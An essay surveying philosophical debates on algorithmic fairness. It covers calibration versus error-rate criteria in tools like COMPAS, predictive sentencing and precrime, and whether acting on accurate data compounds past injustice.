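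In their first example, Ann and Bob use a film recommender whose scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Watching a film one likes is worth 1, watching a film one dislikes is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If p is the chance of liking a film, watching it has an expected value of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so it makes sense to watch whenever p is above 0.5. Ann can follow this rule because her scores are correct. Bob trusts his scores too, and when a film with a score of 0.6 is one he has only a 0.4 chance of liking, he watches it and loses 0.2 on average. If men in general get such scores, the recommender leaves them worse off than women, and its lack of calibration is discriminatory. Counting Bob's mistakes would not measure the harm, since a film he has a 0.1 chance of liking costs him 0.8, four times as much.

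In the other example, a judge decides on parole. Loi and Heitz count a harm of 1 when someone who would not have reoffended stays in prison, and no harm otherwise. The judge starts from calibrated scores and uses separate cutoffs for men and women to equalize the error rates. A "high risk" flag then means a different chance of reoffending for men than for women, so the flags are not calibrated. But men and women who would not reoffend have the same chance of being kept in prison. Neither group is worse off, so Loi and Heitz find no discrimination.

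Hedden could accept this, because the underlying scores are calibrated and he allows different cutoffs for different groups. Loi and Heitz mention a variant that conflicts with his view more directly, in which developers distort the scores themselves until a single cutoff gives equal error rates.

The judge example also depends on whom one averages over. The court in the previous section, which equalized false positive rates at 13.5% in two groups of 1,000 people, would wrongly flag about 68 people in group A and 92 in group B, because more people in B will have no new arrest. The average harm is the same among people who would not be rearrested, but it is higher in B when everyone in each group is counted. Loi and Heitz acknowledge both ways of counting and show that avoiding discrimination doesn't require calibration under either one.

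### The case for error rates

Long denies that fairness requires innocent people in every group to run the same risk of a false positive, even when a false positive means jail. In his example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course by the same standard but sometimes fails a paper that should have passed. If one section has more borderline papers, more of its acceptable papers will fail. A student whose paper wrongly failed can complain about the mistake, but she has no reason to wish she had been in the other section, because the teacher would have given her paper the same grade there. The higher error rate in her section does not show that anyone put her at greater risk because of her section.

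Long also worries about how courts might equalize false positive rates. As Fleisher describes the problem, one could close the gap in COMPAS by raising the scores of white defendants until they were wrongly flagged at the same rate as black defendants, but this would leave no black defendant better off.

Long's argument is convincing when group membership doesn't affect how the evidence is produced, but it is less convincing for race. If two people behave identically but one lives where the police make far more arrests, she will have a longer record and get a higher score. Her score would have been lower if she had belonged to a group that the police mostly leave alone, so she does have a reason to wish she were in that group.

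David Gray Grant's *Equalized Odds Is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) defends a version of equalized odds. His term "evidentiary unfairness" suits cases like hers, where the evidence makes deserving people in one group look undeserving more often than equally deserving people in another. Fleisher places Grant's version close to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not end up worse off than others through bad luck. This gives a moral reason to care about gaps in error rates, but it does not make every gap unfair. In the coin case, the rates differ even though the label is the best possible evidence about everyone in both rooms. The objection also depends on what the tool predicts. If heavy policing has lengthened someone's record, that record is misleading evidence of crime but may be good evidence of rearrest.

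Hellman makes a more modest claim in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). As Loi and Heitz report it, she thinks calibration mainly concerns what to believe about a person, while error rates bear on what to do. Anyone who sets a threshold must weigh false positives against false negatives, and it would be unfair to weigh them differently for different groups. Comparing the ratio of the two error rates across groups may reveal such a difference. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if someone gave less weight to wrongly flagging black defendants than to wrongly flagging white defendants.

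But the ratios can differ without anyone having decided that. In Hedden's rooms, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the algorithm uses the same cutoff for everyone. Groups with different mixtures of clear and borderline cases will usually have different ratios, even when the errors carry the same weight. Hedden notes that Hellman treats an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness and does not say that fairness requires equal ratios. To confirm a suspicion of unfairness, someone would have to find out how the developers or the court chose the threshold.

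### Injustice before anyone acts

All these arguments about error rates depend on what happens to the people scored. Some philosophers, though, think a belief or prediction can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Hedden recounts one of their examples. In 1995, the African American historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club the evening before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman there took him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Perhaps most of the black men she had seen at the club did work there. Even so, her assumption seems objectionable, as well as her request.

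Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, apply a similar idea to predictive models. They hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They argue that unjust societies tend to treat the experience of better-off people as normal and build tools that work best for them, which helps sustain the injustice. Their example is exam-monitoring software that works worse for students with darker skin, partly because camera makers took lighter skin as the norm. The developers have reason to fix this even before any university acts on the results.

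How serious the injustice is depends partly on whether the developers could have avoided the poor performance. It is worse if the cause of the poor performance is itself unjust, or if a powerful body, such as a state or a large technology company, endorses the model. Lazar and Stone can therefore agree with Hedden about the coins, since the extra errors in room B have an innocent statistical cause, nobody in room B is disadvantaged, and nothing is at stake. They add that the game would start to seem less fair if people played it repeatedly, with benefits and burdens attached. They also object to drawing general lessons from a case that lacks the features that make real predictions unjust.

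Lazar and Stone argue against judging only decisions. Officials often cite a prediction to justify a decision, and that justification would be circular if the only test of the prediction were whether it led to good decisions. Lazar and Stone also fear that engineers who adjust models to produce the society they prefer will bypass the democratic process. They suggest testing a model at a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to people with the authority to decide.

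However, applying the principle requires a measure of performance, and different measures can give opposite results. COMPAS did worse for black defendants by false positive rate, but slightly better for them by positive predictive value. Someone must decide which measure matters before asking whether performance could be improved. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) raises a different problem. It argues that predictive justice cannot fully explain why punishing people based on a predictive policing algorithm seems more troubling than punishing them based on a camera-based system.

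### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher thinks the search for a required criterion is a mistake, because people can find counterexamples to every criterion, including calibration. In one of his, a city wants to remove lead paint from houses. Black homeowners are more likely to have it, missing a case could poison a child, and removal is cheap by comparison. The city's system therefore gives every house the maximum score of 10. Among houses that score 10, those with black owners are more likely to have lead paint, so calibration fails, but nobody has been treated unfairly.

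The philosopher Clinton Castro offers a counterexample to the claim that fairness requires equal false positive rates. In his example, officials give vouchers for anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Men commit more violent crimes, so among defendants who would never have been violent, a larger share of men than women get a voucher. The false positive rates are as unequal as those for COMPAS, but giving a nonviolent man free counselling does not harm him.

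Fleisher proposes that meeting or violating a criterion is only evidence about fairness. Fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt in the same way, since an innocent suspect may have left them as the weapon's owner and a guilty one may have worn gloves. An auditor should first ask which moral principles matter in the case and what is already known about the people and institutions involved, then work out what results a fair system would produce. If the actual results differ, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

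This explains how people can sensibly use criteria that conflict. Suppose consumers use a credit score to judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score should be equally informative for black and white users, so a failure of calibration would suggest that the score is unfair. If repayment rates differ between the groups, even a fair score will have unequal false positive rates, so Fleisher says that unequal false positive rates are not evidence of unfairness here.

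Fleisher reaches a different verdict in the COMPAS case. He treats the unequal false positive rates as strong evidence of unfairness that can outweigh the evidence from calibration, although the base rates differ there too. His main reason is that a false positive here sends someone to jail unnecessarily, and he considers a fair distribution of that burden much more important than whether the scores are equally informative. He adds that the difference in rearrest rates is itself evidence of injustice, such as biased policing or unequal economic opportunities, though the same could be true of the difference in loan repayment. The harm of jail explains why the gap in false positive rates matters more in court, but whether the gap counts against the tool depends on what it is evidence of. An auditor who already knows the base rates learns little more about this particular tool from a gap that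 any calibrated tool would produce. The gap may still be a sign of injustice in the society where the court uses the tool. Fleisher intends his account to cover both, and is sceptical of separating an algorithm's own bias from the injustice around it. An auditor who has to recommend a remedy will need to separate them anyway, because changing the scores will not fix biased policing.

Fleisher warns against removing the evidence of a problem without fixing the problem, as a developer would by raising white defendants' scores to equalize the false positive rates. He is therefore more comfortable with auditors using the criteria to examine a tool than with engineers using them as targets when they build one.

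### What a court could conclude

The tool that flags everyone with a score of 0.8 is calibrated, but it wrongly flags 20% of the people in group A who will have no new arrest and only 5.9% of those in group B.

If Hedden is right, the gap does not make the tool unfair, and the court should consider remedies other than rebuilding it. He compares this to congestion charges, which take a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. A city could keep the charge and lower poor people's taxes. Similarly, a court could keep the scores and change the thresholds or what happens to people above them. Neither Hedden's argument nor Hu's would settle whether the court may detain a defendant who scores 0.8. But if Hu is right, the court could not cite calibration by group as proof that a particular defendant's score is correct.

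On Loi and Heitz's view, the court would first have to determine how being flagged affects people. If it keeps them in jail, harmless people in group A are worse off than harmless people in group B, and the court has to answer a possible charge of discrimination. If being flagged only gets people a useful voucher, the same difference in error rates does not harm group A. Equalizing the error rates might answer the charge of discrimination, but Loi and Heitz allow that using the tool could still be impermissible for other reasons.

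On Grant's view, the court should examine the evidence behind the scores, and in particular whether arrest records make harmless people in group A look dangerous. Lazar and Stone would ask whether group A is systematically disadvantaged and whether the developers could have served it better. Fleisher would have the court find out why the rates differ before relying on the tool. A court could still misuse a tool that passed all of these inquiries. Hedden himself says that people can put a perfectly fair algorithm to "blatantly nefarious uses".

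## Why can a tool pass the fairness criteria and still be wrong to use?

A court that has shown its tool to be fair must still justify acting on the scores. We can see what the criteria leave out by changing three things about the use of a tool like COMPAS, one at a time: the racial disparity, the action that follows a high score, and the accuracy of the scores.

### Remove the disparity

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. He points out that jailing people before trial because of their risk is a form of "precrime", since it aims to prevent future crimes rather than punish past ones. Critics have long argued that this fails to respect people as responsible agents, and their objection would still apply if the tool's error rates were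 equal across racial groups.

In the invented example from earlier, suppose the court jails everyone it flags. With a single cutoff, it jails 140 people who would have had no new arrest, 100 in group A and 40 in group B. If it uses a lottery to equalize both error rates between the groups, it jails about 160 such people, 68 in A and 92 in B. Equalizing the rates therefore puts about 20 more people in jail who would have had no new arrest. The fact that such people in the other group ran the same risk does not justify jailing any of them.

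The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between cases where what a person is due depends on what others get and cases where it does not. The statistical criteria compare groups, so they can capture only complaints that involve a comparison. They miss the complaint of someone who says that the state may not jail her for a crime she has not committed, because it doesn't depend on how anyone else is treated.

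Narayanan takes no side on precrime, so his thought experiment shows only that equal error rates are not enough to justify detention. Showing that detention is unjustified takes a further argument, and he cites one by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson. They asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is a grave harm, which only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. In effect, their survey provides estimates of the harms B and H from the first section's calculation, and the estimate of H is large. Narayanan accepts that other methods might give other results. The argument also depends on the limits of today's tools, and a much better tool could in principle identify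 such people.

Narayanan's other main example is hiring. Some employers screen applicants with automated personality tests, including a game in which candidates choose how long to wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders check whether the scores predict job performance. When journalists tested one video-analysis tool, Retorio, the same video got a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

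A worthless tool can pass a bias audit. If a tool rejects each applicant with 70% probability, it rejects about 70% of the good candidates and 70% of the bad ones in every group, which satisfies both equalized odds and equal selection rates. Narayanan thinks such tools harm applicants even without disparity, because it is demeaning to have to work out what tricks will get them past a machine. Employers use these tools mostly to hire for low-paid work in shops and call centres. Better-paid workers rarely face such tests, but an audit that compares groups within one employer's pool of applicants cannot detect this.

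### Keep the score and change the action

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that if a high-risk score led to support instead of restraint, a higher false positive rate among black defendants would be less of a concern, and even an asset. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Grant with the same point. COMPAS has the same false positive rates whether the people it flags are jailed or given a place in a training course. If error rates alone determined whether a use was fair, both uses would be equally fair. Most people would object only to the first, so they must also be judging by something else.

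Mayson's explanation starts from the difference between risk and blame. Punishment expresses condemnation, so it requires a judgment that the person is to blame for something. A risk score only estimates what will happen, and a victim of circumstances can be as risky as a ruthless manipulator. A risk estimate can justify only the response that does the most good, counting the harm of the response itself. Because the risk of arrest is largely a product of disadvantage, Mayson thinks the default response should be help with things like housing, work and medical treatment. She would still allow detention for the few people who pose an acute threat to an identifiable person or group.

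One of Mayson's examples is a program for people returning from prison, run by two federal judges in Pennsylvania. It admits only people with a medium-to-high risk of violent reoffending. Volunteers and officials help them find homes and jobs, restore suspended driving licences and clear old arrests from their records. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people who did not take part. The figures come from the program's own annual report, and Mayson discloses that she once volunteered there. The program shows that a court can use high risk scores to decide whom to help. The figures are weaker evidence of how much the help achieved, because people who join such a program may differ from those who don't.

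Changing the action taken on a prediction changes which error rates matter and how much, but it seldom makes all of them irrelevant. If a COMPAS flag had led to help, the 461 white defendants who were rearrested but had not been flagged would have missed out on it. False positives would be a benefit only if there were enough help for everyone who needed it. If places were scarce, each wrongly flagged person might take one from somebody who needed it more.

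Officials can also call a programme support when it is mostly a threat. Mayson's example is "focused deterrence", in which police offer social services to people at high risk of involvement in violence and threaten them with harsher penalties for small offences. In practice, she reports, the services tend to be neglected.

She accepts the statistical criteria because a tool for directing help has to measure risk accurately. She wants people with the same risk to get the same score whatever their race, a given score to indicate the same average risk in each racial group, and the tool to rank people equally well in each group. But these criteria apply only to the scores. She thinks policymakers should decide separately what to do about the risk.

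### Perfect the prediction

If COMPAS never made a mistake, every defendant would score either 0 or 1. Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions in the impossibility theorem, so calibration and equalized odds would both hold, and no flagged defendant could truthfully say that the prediction about him was wrong.

A court could still do more harm than good by acting on these scores. Even when p is 1 in the first section's calculation, detention is justified only if the new crime would be worse than the detention. Certainty that someone will shoplift does not make months in jail the lesser harm. Mayson adds that a risk score estimates what will happen if circumstances stay as they are. Even a perfect score therefore would not show that jail was the only way to prevent the crime.

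Other objections concern what punishment is for. *Does predictive sentencing make sense?* (Castro, Rubel and Schwartz, 2024) opens with Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin in 2013 of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. His lawyer and the prosecutor agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's COMPAS forecast, called it "about as bad as it could be", and gave him two years in state prison. Castro and colleagues define *predictive sentencing* as lengthening a convicted person's sentence solely because of a high predicted risk of reoffending or rearrest, and they argue that no plausible theory of punishment supports it.

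Castro and colleagues' case against consequentialist theories, which justify punishment by its good effects, is largely empirical. They cite a 2017 review by David Roodman, whose best estimate was that additional incarceration has zero effect on crime in the United States. Prison stops people from committing crimes outside while they are held, but it may make them more likely to offend after release. They also cite estimates that California's three-strikes law, which imposes long sentences on repeat offenders, deters about 31,000 crimes a year for $4.6 billion, or roughly $148,000 per crime. Spending the same money on police might prevent around a million crimes, at about $4,600 each.

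These figures come from sentencing by courts that cannot know what defendants will do. If a judge knew that a defendant would kill someone next year, locking him up for that year would save a life, whatever effect prison has on average. The empirical argument therefore gets weaker as predictions improve.

Castro and colleagues also argue that a theory of punishment cannot justify the extra year. Punishment, as they define it, is a response to an offence that someone has already committed, while the extra year is a response to a crime that has not happened. They concede that a theory of crime control might justify it. But then a judge could call the extra year preventive detention, and we would be back at the dispute over precrime.

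Mayson mentions a view that is harder for Castro and colleagues to dismiss. Some theorists hold that an offender deserves a sentence within a certain range, and that a court may consider risk when choosing within it. If Zilly deserved anything from one to two years for his theft, the forecast did not cause the judge to punish him more than he deserved. To condemn his sentence, Castro and colleagues would then have to rely on the evidence that the extra year does no good, or on their complaint that predictive sentencing gives different sentences for identical crimes.

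Tashmia Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, favours negative retributivism, the theory that the state may punish only the guilty, and never more than their crimes deserve. She connects this to a right to be treated as an individual. Following the legal scholar Ben Eidelson, she takes this right to require that we see people's past choices as their own and recognize that they can reflect on their harmful impulses and control them. Punishing someone for a forecast violates both the retributive limit and this right, however fair the tool. Sabera thinks this holds even if the predicted crime is an atrocity, and she compares such a case to killing the young Hitler. She would allow preventive detention in rare cases, based on highly suspicious actions rather than predictions.

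Sabera's appeal to self-control is convincing for a defendant with a 60% chance of reoffending, and Castro and colleagues similarly say that the odds are the offender's to beat. Both arguments depend on uncertainty, because a perfect prediction leaves no odds to beat. The appeal to desert applies even when the prediction is perfect. If a man is certain to commit a robbery next year, he still has not committed it when the judge sentences him, so he cannot deserve punishment for it yet.

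The objection from desert applies only to punishment. States quarantine people with infectious diseases without blaming them, and the philosopher Derk Pereboom has proposed a quarantine model of criminal justice, which Castro and colleagues leave aside. Perfect prediction would leave the case against predictive sentencing mostly intact, but it would make preventive detention easier to defend. It would also strengthen a different worry. Eidelson notes in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020) that some concerns "gain force in proportion to the algorithms' accuracy".

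### Failing a criterion without doing wrong

The free counselling vouchers and the lead removal in the previous section each failed a criterion without wronging anyone. Fleisher reports another case, from Grant, in which a credit-scoring algorithm overestimates the risk that some black applicants will default. These applicants are all so far below the lender's risk cutoff that they get their loans anyway, so the error doesn't change how anyone is treated.

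Fleisher also describes a college that scores applicants on their chance of graduating and raises the scores of black applicants to promote diversity and redress past injustice. A black applicant with a score of 7 is then less likely to graduate than a white applicant with a 7, so the scores are not calibrated by race. Fleisher considers this fair but acknowledges that affirmative action is controversial. Grant's case is better evidence because it does not depend on a disputed policy.

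Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that whether a criterion matches a fair distribution depends partly on what the outcome does to people and what claim they have to it. In their hiring example, every candidate benefits from an interview, but in their lending example, a loan helps a borrower who can repay it and harms one who will default. If a bank equalized selection rates by lending to more people who would default, it would harm the people it meant to help.

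### The search for a single test

Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, thinks researchers ran into these counterexamples because they mistakenly sought a single formal criterion that a system would meet if and only if it was morally permissible to use. A criterion is not necessary for permissibility if a permissible system can fail it, and not sufficient if an impermissible system can meet it. Beigang finds that none of the popular criteria is both necessary and sufficient, and that many are neither.

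Beigang proposes to separate the fairness of predictions from the fairness of decisions. In his model, a decision system consists of two functions. The first takes facts about a person, such as income and repayment history, and returns a probability. The second takes that probability, and sometimes the facts as well, and returns a decision based on how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. *Predictive fairness* requires that the first function make no systematic errors about a particular group. *Allocative fairness* requires that the second produce a just distribution of goods. Scantamburlo and colleagues held that only the whole system can be fair or unfair, whereas Beigang thinks predictions and decisions can each be unfair in their own way.

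This handles the change from jail to services well, since the first function stays the same and the second changes. It handles precrime less well, because a court could distribute detention justly between groups and still have no right to detain anyone for a predicted crime. Whether a tool may be used therefore seems to depend on at least one question besides whether its predictions are biased and whether the shares are fair.

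Narayanan goes further and alleges a "category error". He argues that if fairness is a statistical property of an algorithm, it has little bearing on harm or justice. If it is instead a property of the whole system, including the institution and the people it judges, nobody can assess it by looking at the algorithm alone. But his own examples suggest that "little bearing" is too strong. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool after finding a gender bias, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. In both cases, a disparity in the algorithm's results pointed to a real problem that its owners could address.

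Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that a tool can pass the fairness criteria and still be wrong to use because the criteria cover only a single moment of decision. He calls this narrow approach *formal algorithmic fairness*. A college that judges all applicants by the same grades and test scores is fair in this sense, but it carries forward the inequality between the schools they attended. Green would instead judge an algorithm by whether it helps to reduce social hierarchies in practice, an approach he calls *substantive algorithmic fairness*. He argues that reformers should reduce both the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm that follows an unfavourable one.

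Green presents this as a way around the impossibility theorem. If base rates became equal, the criteria would no longer have to conflict, and if a high score did less damage, unequal errors would matter less. But equalizing base rates could take generations, and judges have to decide cases now, while the rates still differ. Reducing the damage from a high score is more practical, because a court can change how it uses scores much sooner than a country can equalize its schools.

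### What defenders of the criteria can accept

Defenders of the criteria can reply that they never claimed a tool may be used just because it passes. Hedden treats calibration as necessary for fairness, not as sufficient for permissible use. Hellman and Fleisher treat the criteria as evidence. Narayanan himself, in a textbook he co-wrote, calls them "at best diagnostics" that can alert people to discrimination.

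Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that procedural fairness has exactly one formal criterion, equal predictive values across groups, and rejects equal error rates as an independent requirement. But he also requires that a procedure serve a legitimate purpose, that the burdens on individuals be proportionate, and that the results fit a just distribution of benefits and burdens in society. A tool can therefore meet his formal criterion and still be wrong to use because it fails one of these other requirements.

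The three-step argument does little to challenge these writers, who already accept its conclusion, but it does count against a common practice. Fleisher observes that engineers who build a criterion into a tool's training treat meeting it as sufficient for fairness. Green observes that people in policy debates often assume a "fair" algorithm is appropriate to use. Companies benefit from the same confusion when they advertise their bias audits but nobody outside the company can check their tools' validity.

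Equal false positive rates also cannot be a necessary condition for every permissible use, because the counselling vouchers are permissible without them. A defender could limit the condition to uses that impose a burden, but an auditor would then have to find out what happens to the people flagged before knowing whether the condition applies. Hinsch's definition of discrimination already requires this step, since it covers only practices that impose unreasonable disadvantages.

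COMPAS comes fairly close to meeting Hinsch's formal criterion, because its flags are about equally predictive for black and white defendants. Zilly could accept that and still object that a second year in prison was out of proportion to stealing a lawnmower and some tools.

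## Is it wrong to act on accurate data that record past injustice?

Zilly objected to how the judge used his score, but other people can object to how the facts behind their scores came about. Sandy, for example, emptied her savings account because of an unjust housing system, and a landlord's tool would give her a worse score for it. Some philosophers think this gives the landlord a reason not to turn her away. They disagree about what the reason is, and the answer affects which people a decision-maker should favour.

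### Hellman's principle

Hellman argues that if an action will compound a prior injustice, that is a reason against it. This principle differs from a duty to make society more just and from a duty to compensate victims. It applies to anyone deciding how to treat a victim, even someone who did not cause the injustice and has done her share to reform institutions. Hellman's 2024 article in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* keeps the principle from the 2020 draft.

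An actor compounds an injustice if she takes the injustice or its immediate effects as her reason for acting and her action deepens or entrenches the harm. Hellman chose the word "compound" because it covers both conditions. A compound is a mixture, and to compound a problem is to make it worse.

Her first case is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse, who is therefore more likely than other women to die in the coming year. A life insurer that sets prices by risk will charge Amy more because she is abused, which adds a financial loss to the physical and emotional harm. Leaving her abuser would not lower her premium, because women who leave face an especially high risk of murder.

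In the second case, Aliyah went to poor schools because of an unjust distribution of resources, and she lacks skills that many employers want. An employer who rejects her for lacking them may know nothing about her schooling. Hellman thinks this employer also compounds the injustice, though it is less responsible than the state. It chooses and weights its own hiring criteria, and it cannot ignore that injustice is why some applicants have poor skills. The first condition includes the immediate effects of an injustice because of cases like this. Otherwise the principle would rarely apply, since few employers or lenders reject people for being victims.

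In the third case, employers have discriminated against Darnell because of his race, so he earns less than he otherwise would. A lender knows that judging applicants by income will exclude many black people, so it uses machine learning to look for other predictors and settles on credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have affected all of these too. Low pay or predatory loans can ruin a credit record, the stress of discrimination can damage health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. Hellman thinks more realistic substitutes, such as rent payments, education or occupation, could have the same problem.

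She does not want lenders to stop looking for better predictors. She thinks an algorithm will break the link with past discrimination only if its designers direct it to, and she suggests requiring it to reduce the disparity between groups as well as to predict well. If this makes the predictions much worse, she takes that as a sign that using big data risks compounding a lot of injustice. The sign is not conclusive, because groups can also differ for reasons unrelated to injustice.

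Darnell's case fits the word "immediate" only loosely. Discrimination lowers his salary, his lower salary reduces his chance of marrying, and the lender then reacts to his being single. If his being single counts as an immediate effect of discrimination, so does almost any fact about the life of someone whom injustice has made poor. The principle would then apply to a great many decisions, so it matters how strong the reason is.

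Hellman gives no formula for weighing compounded injustice against other reasons. She thinks compounding an injustice counts for more than the harm alone, but that other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a woman may leave a violent partner even if his violence stems from abuse he suffered and the separation will add to the damage. At times she has put the point more strongly. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, she argued for a general duty to avoid compounding injustice and concluded that some policies are wrong because they compound it.

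In Amy's case, Hellman thinks the reason is strong enough that the insurer should not charge her more. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. The 50 who have suffered abuse cost it $600 a year each, and the others cost it $300. If it charges everyone $315, it covers its costs, and the abused women save $285 each while the others pay $15 more. But a competitor could offer to insure the other 950 for $300 each, leaving the first insurer with only its most expensive customers. Hellman therefore thinks it may take a law to stop all insurers from charging abused women more, and many American states have such a law.

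For Aliyah and Darnell, the answer depends on the job or loan and on the consequences of choosing a weaker candidate. Hellman accepts that the principle may help only people who fall just short. A lender that normally requires a 0.8 chance of repayment might approve Darnell if his chance were 0.78 but refuse him if it were 0.5.

### Eidelson's alternative

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) agrees that accurate selection can be objectionable, but he objects because of the selection's future effects. Inequality is *patterned* when a socially salient group, such as a race or sex, is disproportionately represented among the worse off. Eidelson argues that this pattern harms a society in ways that the same amount of inequality without the pattern would not.

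One harm is that stereotypes can become self-confirming. If race correlates with a skill, employers may use race as a proxy for it. People who expect employers to reject them then have less reason to acquire the skill, which strengthens the correlation. Segregation makes this worse, because people who live and socialize mostly within a disadvantaged group have fewer contacts who can help them find opportunities. Stigma also makes the rest of society more willing to accept the group's problems as normal or to punish its members for them. Eidelson's example is that America responded more harshly to crack cocaine in black communities than to opioids in white ones.

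Choosing people by merit tends to sustain the pattern, since disadvantage leaves people with fewer of the qualities that employers and lenders look for. Eidelson's objection would therefore apply even to an omniscient decision-maker who picked the candidates who would perform best. Real predictions usually make the problem worse, because future high performers in a disadvantaged group tend to look less promising than other future high performers.

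The tool that gives everyone a score of 0.8 or 0.2 illustrates this if it predicts success in a job instead of arrest. Of the 1,000 applicants in each group, 500 in group A and 320 in group B would succeed. An employer who knew which applicants would succeed and chose only from them, without regard to group, would fill about 39% of its jobs from group B. An employer who hired everyone with a score of 0.8 would hire 500 people from A and 200 from B, so only 29% of its jobs would go to group B. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but a larger share of B's future successes than of A's have low scores.

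Eidelson's objection does not depend on how the pattern arose. He thinks the case for reducing racial inequality in the United States would be just as strong if the same conditions had come about innocently. His objection also does not require that anyone has wronged the particular person who loses out. On his view, anti-discrimination rules protect her because improving her position would help weaken the pattern. Other people may be just as badly off and get no such protection.

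Eidelson's argument is about consequences, so it can sometimes favour strict criteria. Suppose a bank's accurate predictions lead it to lend to very few black applicants. If the bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, racial inequality might get worse. Eidelson would then prefer the original criteria, despite the greater disparity in lending.

His account also covers some cases that Hellman's principle does not. A minimum height for prison guards excludes more women than men. Injustice did not cause the difference in average height, so the rule does not compound an injustice, as Hellman acknowledges. But the rule could still help keep women out of a traditionally male job.

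*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) observes that Hellman stresses an illegitimate starting condition, whereas for Eidelson a severe pattern of unequal opportunity is enough. It discusses a healthcare algorithm that chose patients for extra care based on how much their earlier care had cost. The American healthcare system spends less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care black patients needed. Both philosophers could object to the algorithm, but so could someone who cared only about accuracy, because the hospitals wanted to predict need and the tool predicted cost. The case therefore does not help us choose between the two accounts.

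### Is compounding a wrong of its own?

Eidelson argues that Hellman's cases seem wrong because of other features, and that once we set these aside, her principle has nothing left to explain.

The victims in Hellman's cases are already badly off through no fault of their own. Many people think we should avoid making things worse for anyone in that position, a concern that Eidelson calls *prioritarian regard*. It gives the insurer a reason not to charge Amy more, but it would give the same reason if she were equally badly off because of an illness. It also applies whether or not the new burden is connected to the old one. If Amy's employer is choosing whom to lay off, for reasons unrelated to the abuse, prioritarian regard counts in her favour just as it does with the insurer, but Hellman's principle does not apply.

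Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, also thinks a different duty explains the cases better, namely a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. This duty still distinguishes injustice from bad luck, but it does not depend on the actor's reasons. He allows that we may need to combine it with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice, which would bring back some of what Hellman wanted.

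Hellman is unsure whether her principle should cover misfortune. In another of her cases, Brett grew up in a family where crime was common, and his father and older brother are in prison. Officials deciding on his parole know that crime in the family predicts reoffending. If it seems wrong to hold this against him, there may also be a reason not to compound misfortune. Hellman does not reject this possibility, but she limits her principle to injustice because she is more confident about that. Extending it to misfortune would bring her view closer to prioritarian regard, though she would still require a connection between the earlier harm and the new one.

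Eidelson also thinks that people who exploit an injustice can express acceptance of it. An insurer that treats domestic abuse as one more pricing variable may seem to find it tolerable. To show that this objection doesn't depend on compounding an injustice, he imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. An employer rejects her because of a generalization about black candidates that is true only because of injustice to others. Her rejection seems objectionable in much the same way as Amy's premium, although it compounds little or no injustice to her.

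He then describes a case without this kind of exploitation. A state uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. Child abuse gave one prisoner a personality trait that makes him more prone to violence, and the test measures that trait. The trait would predict violence even in a world without child abuse, so the state makes no use of the injustice. Hellman's principle still applies, because the state relies on an effect of the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally badly off, dangerous and responsible for their circumstances.

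Our willingness to keep the prisoner in prison does not show that Hellman's reason is absent, because if he is dangerous, the need to protect other people could outweigh it. Another of Eidelson's cases involves much lower stakes. A company that opens shops wherever there is unmet demand opens one next to a business that is struggling after a robbery. Eidelson thinks that staying away to let the business recover would be an act of charity, which the owner has no right to expect. This seems right, but a business has no claim to be free of competitors in the first place, whereas Aliyah arguably has a claim to a fair chance at a job.

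According to Eidelson, the actor in both cases at most knows about an unjust history and does not act because of it. He asks how this differs from a situation Hellman permits, in which someone knowingly makes a victim worse off for reasons unrelated to the injustice. In Aliyah's case, Hellman answers that employers choose their own criteria and are responsible for the results. But a company is also responsible for where it opens its shops, so responsibility does not seem to distinguish the two situations.

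In a reply in the same journal, Hellman agrees that patterned inequality does harm and that we have reason not to entrench it, but denies that this fully explains what is troubling about algorithmic prediction. Eidelson reports that she still thinks compounding an injustice is wrong whatever it expresses, and that she suggests the two of them may simply have different intuitions. He responds that we should compare our reactions to cases and also ask whether the principles behind our intuitions are plausible. His argument is stronger on cases like the personality test, but the thought that Amy's insurer itself wrongs her is harder to dismiss.

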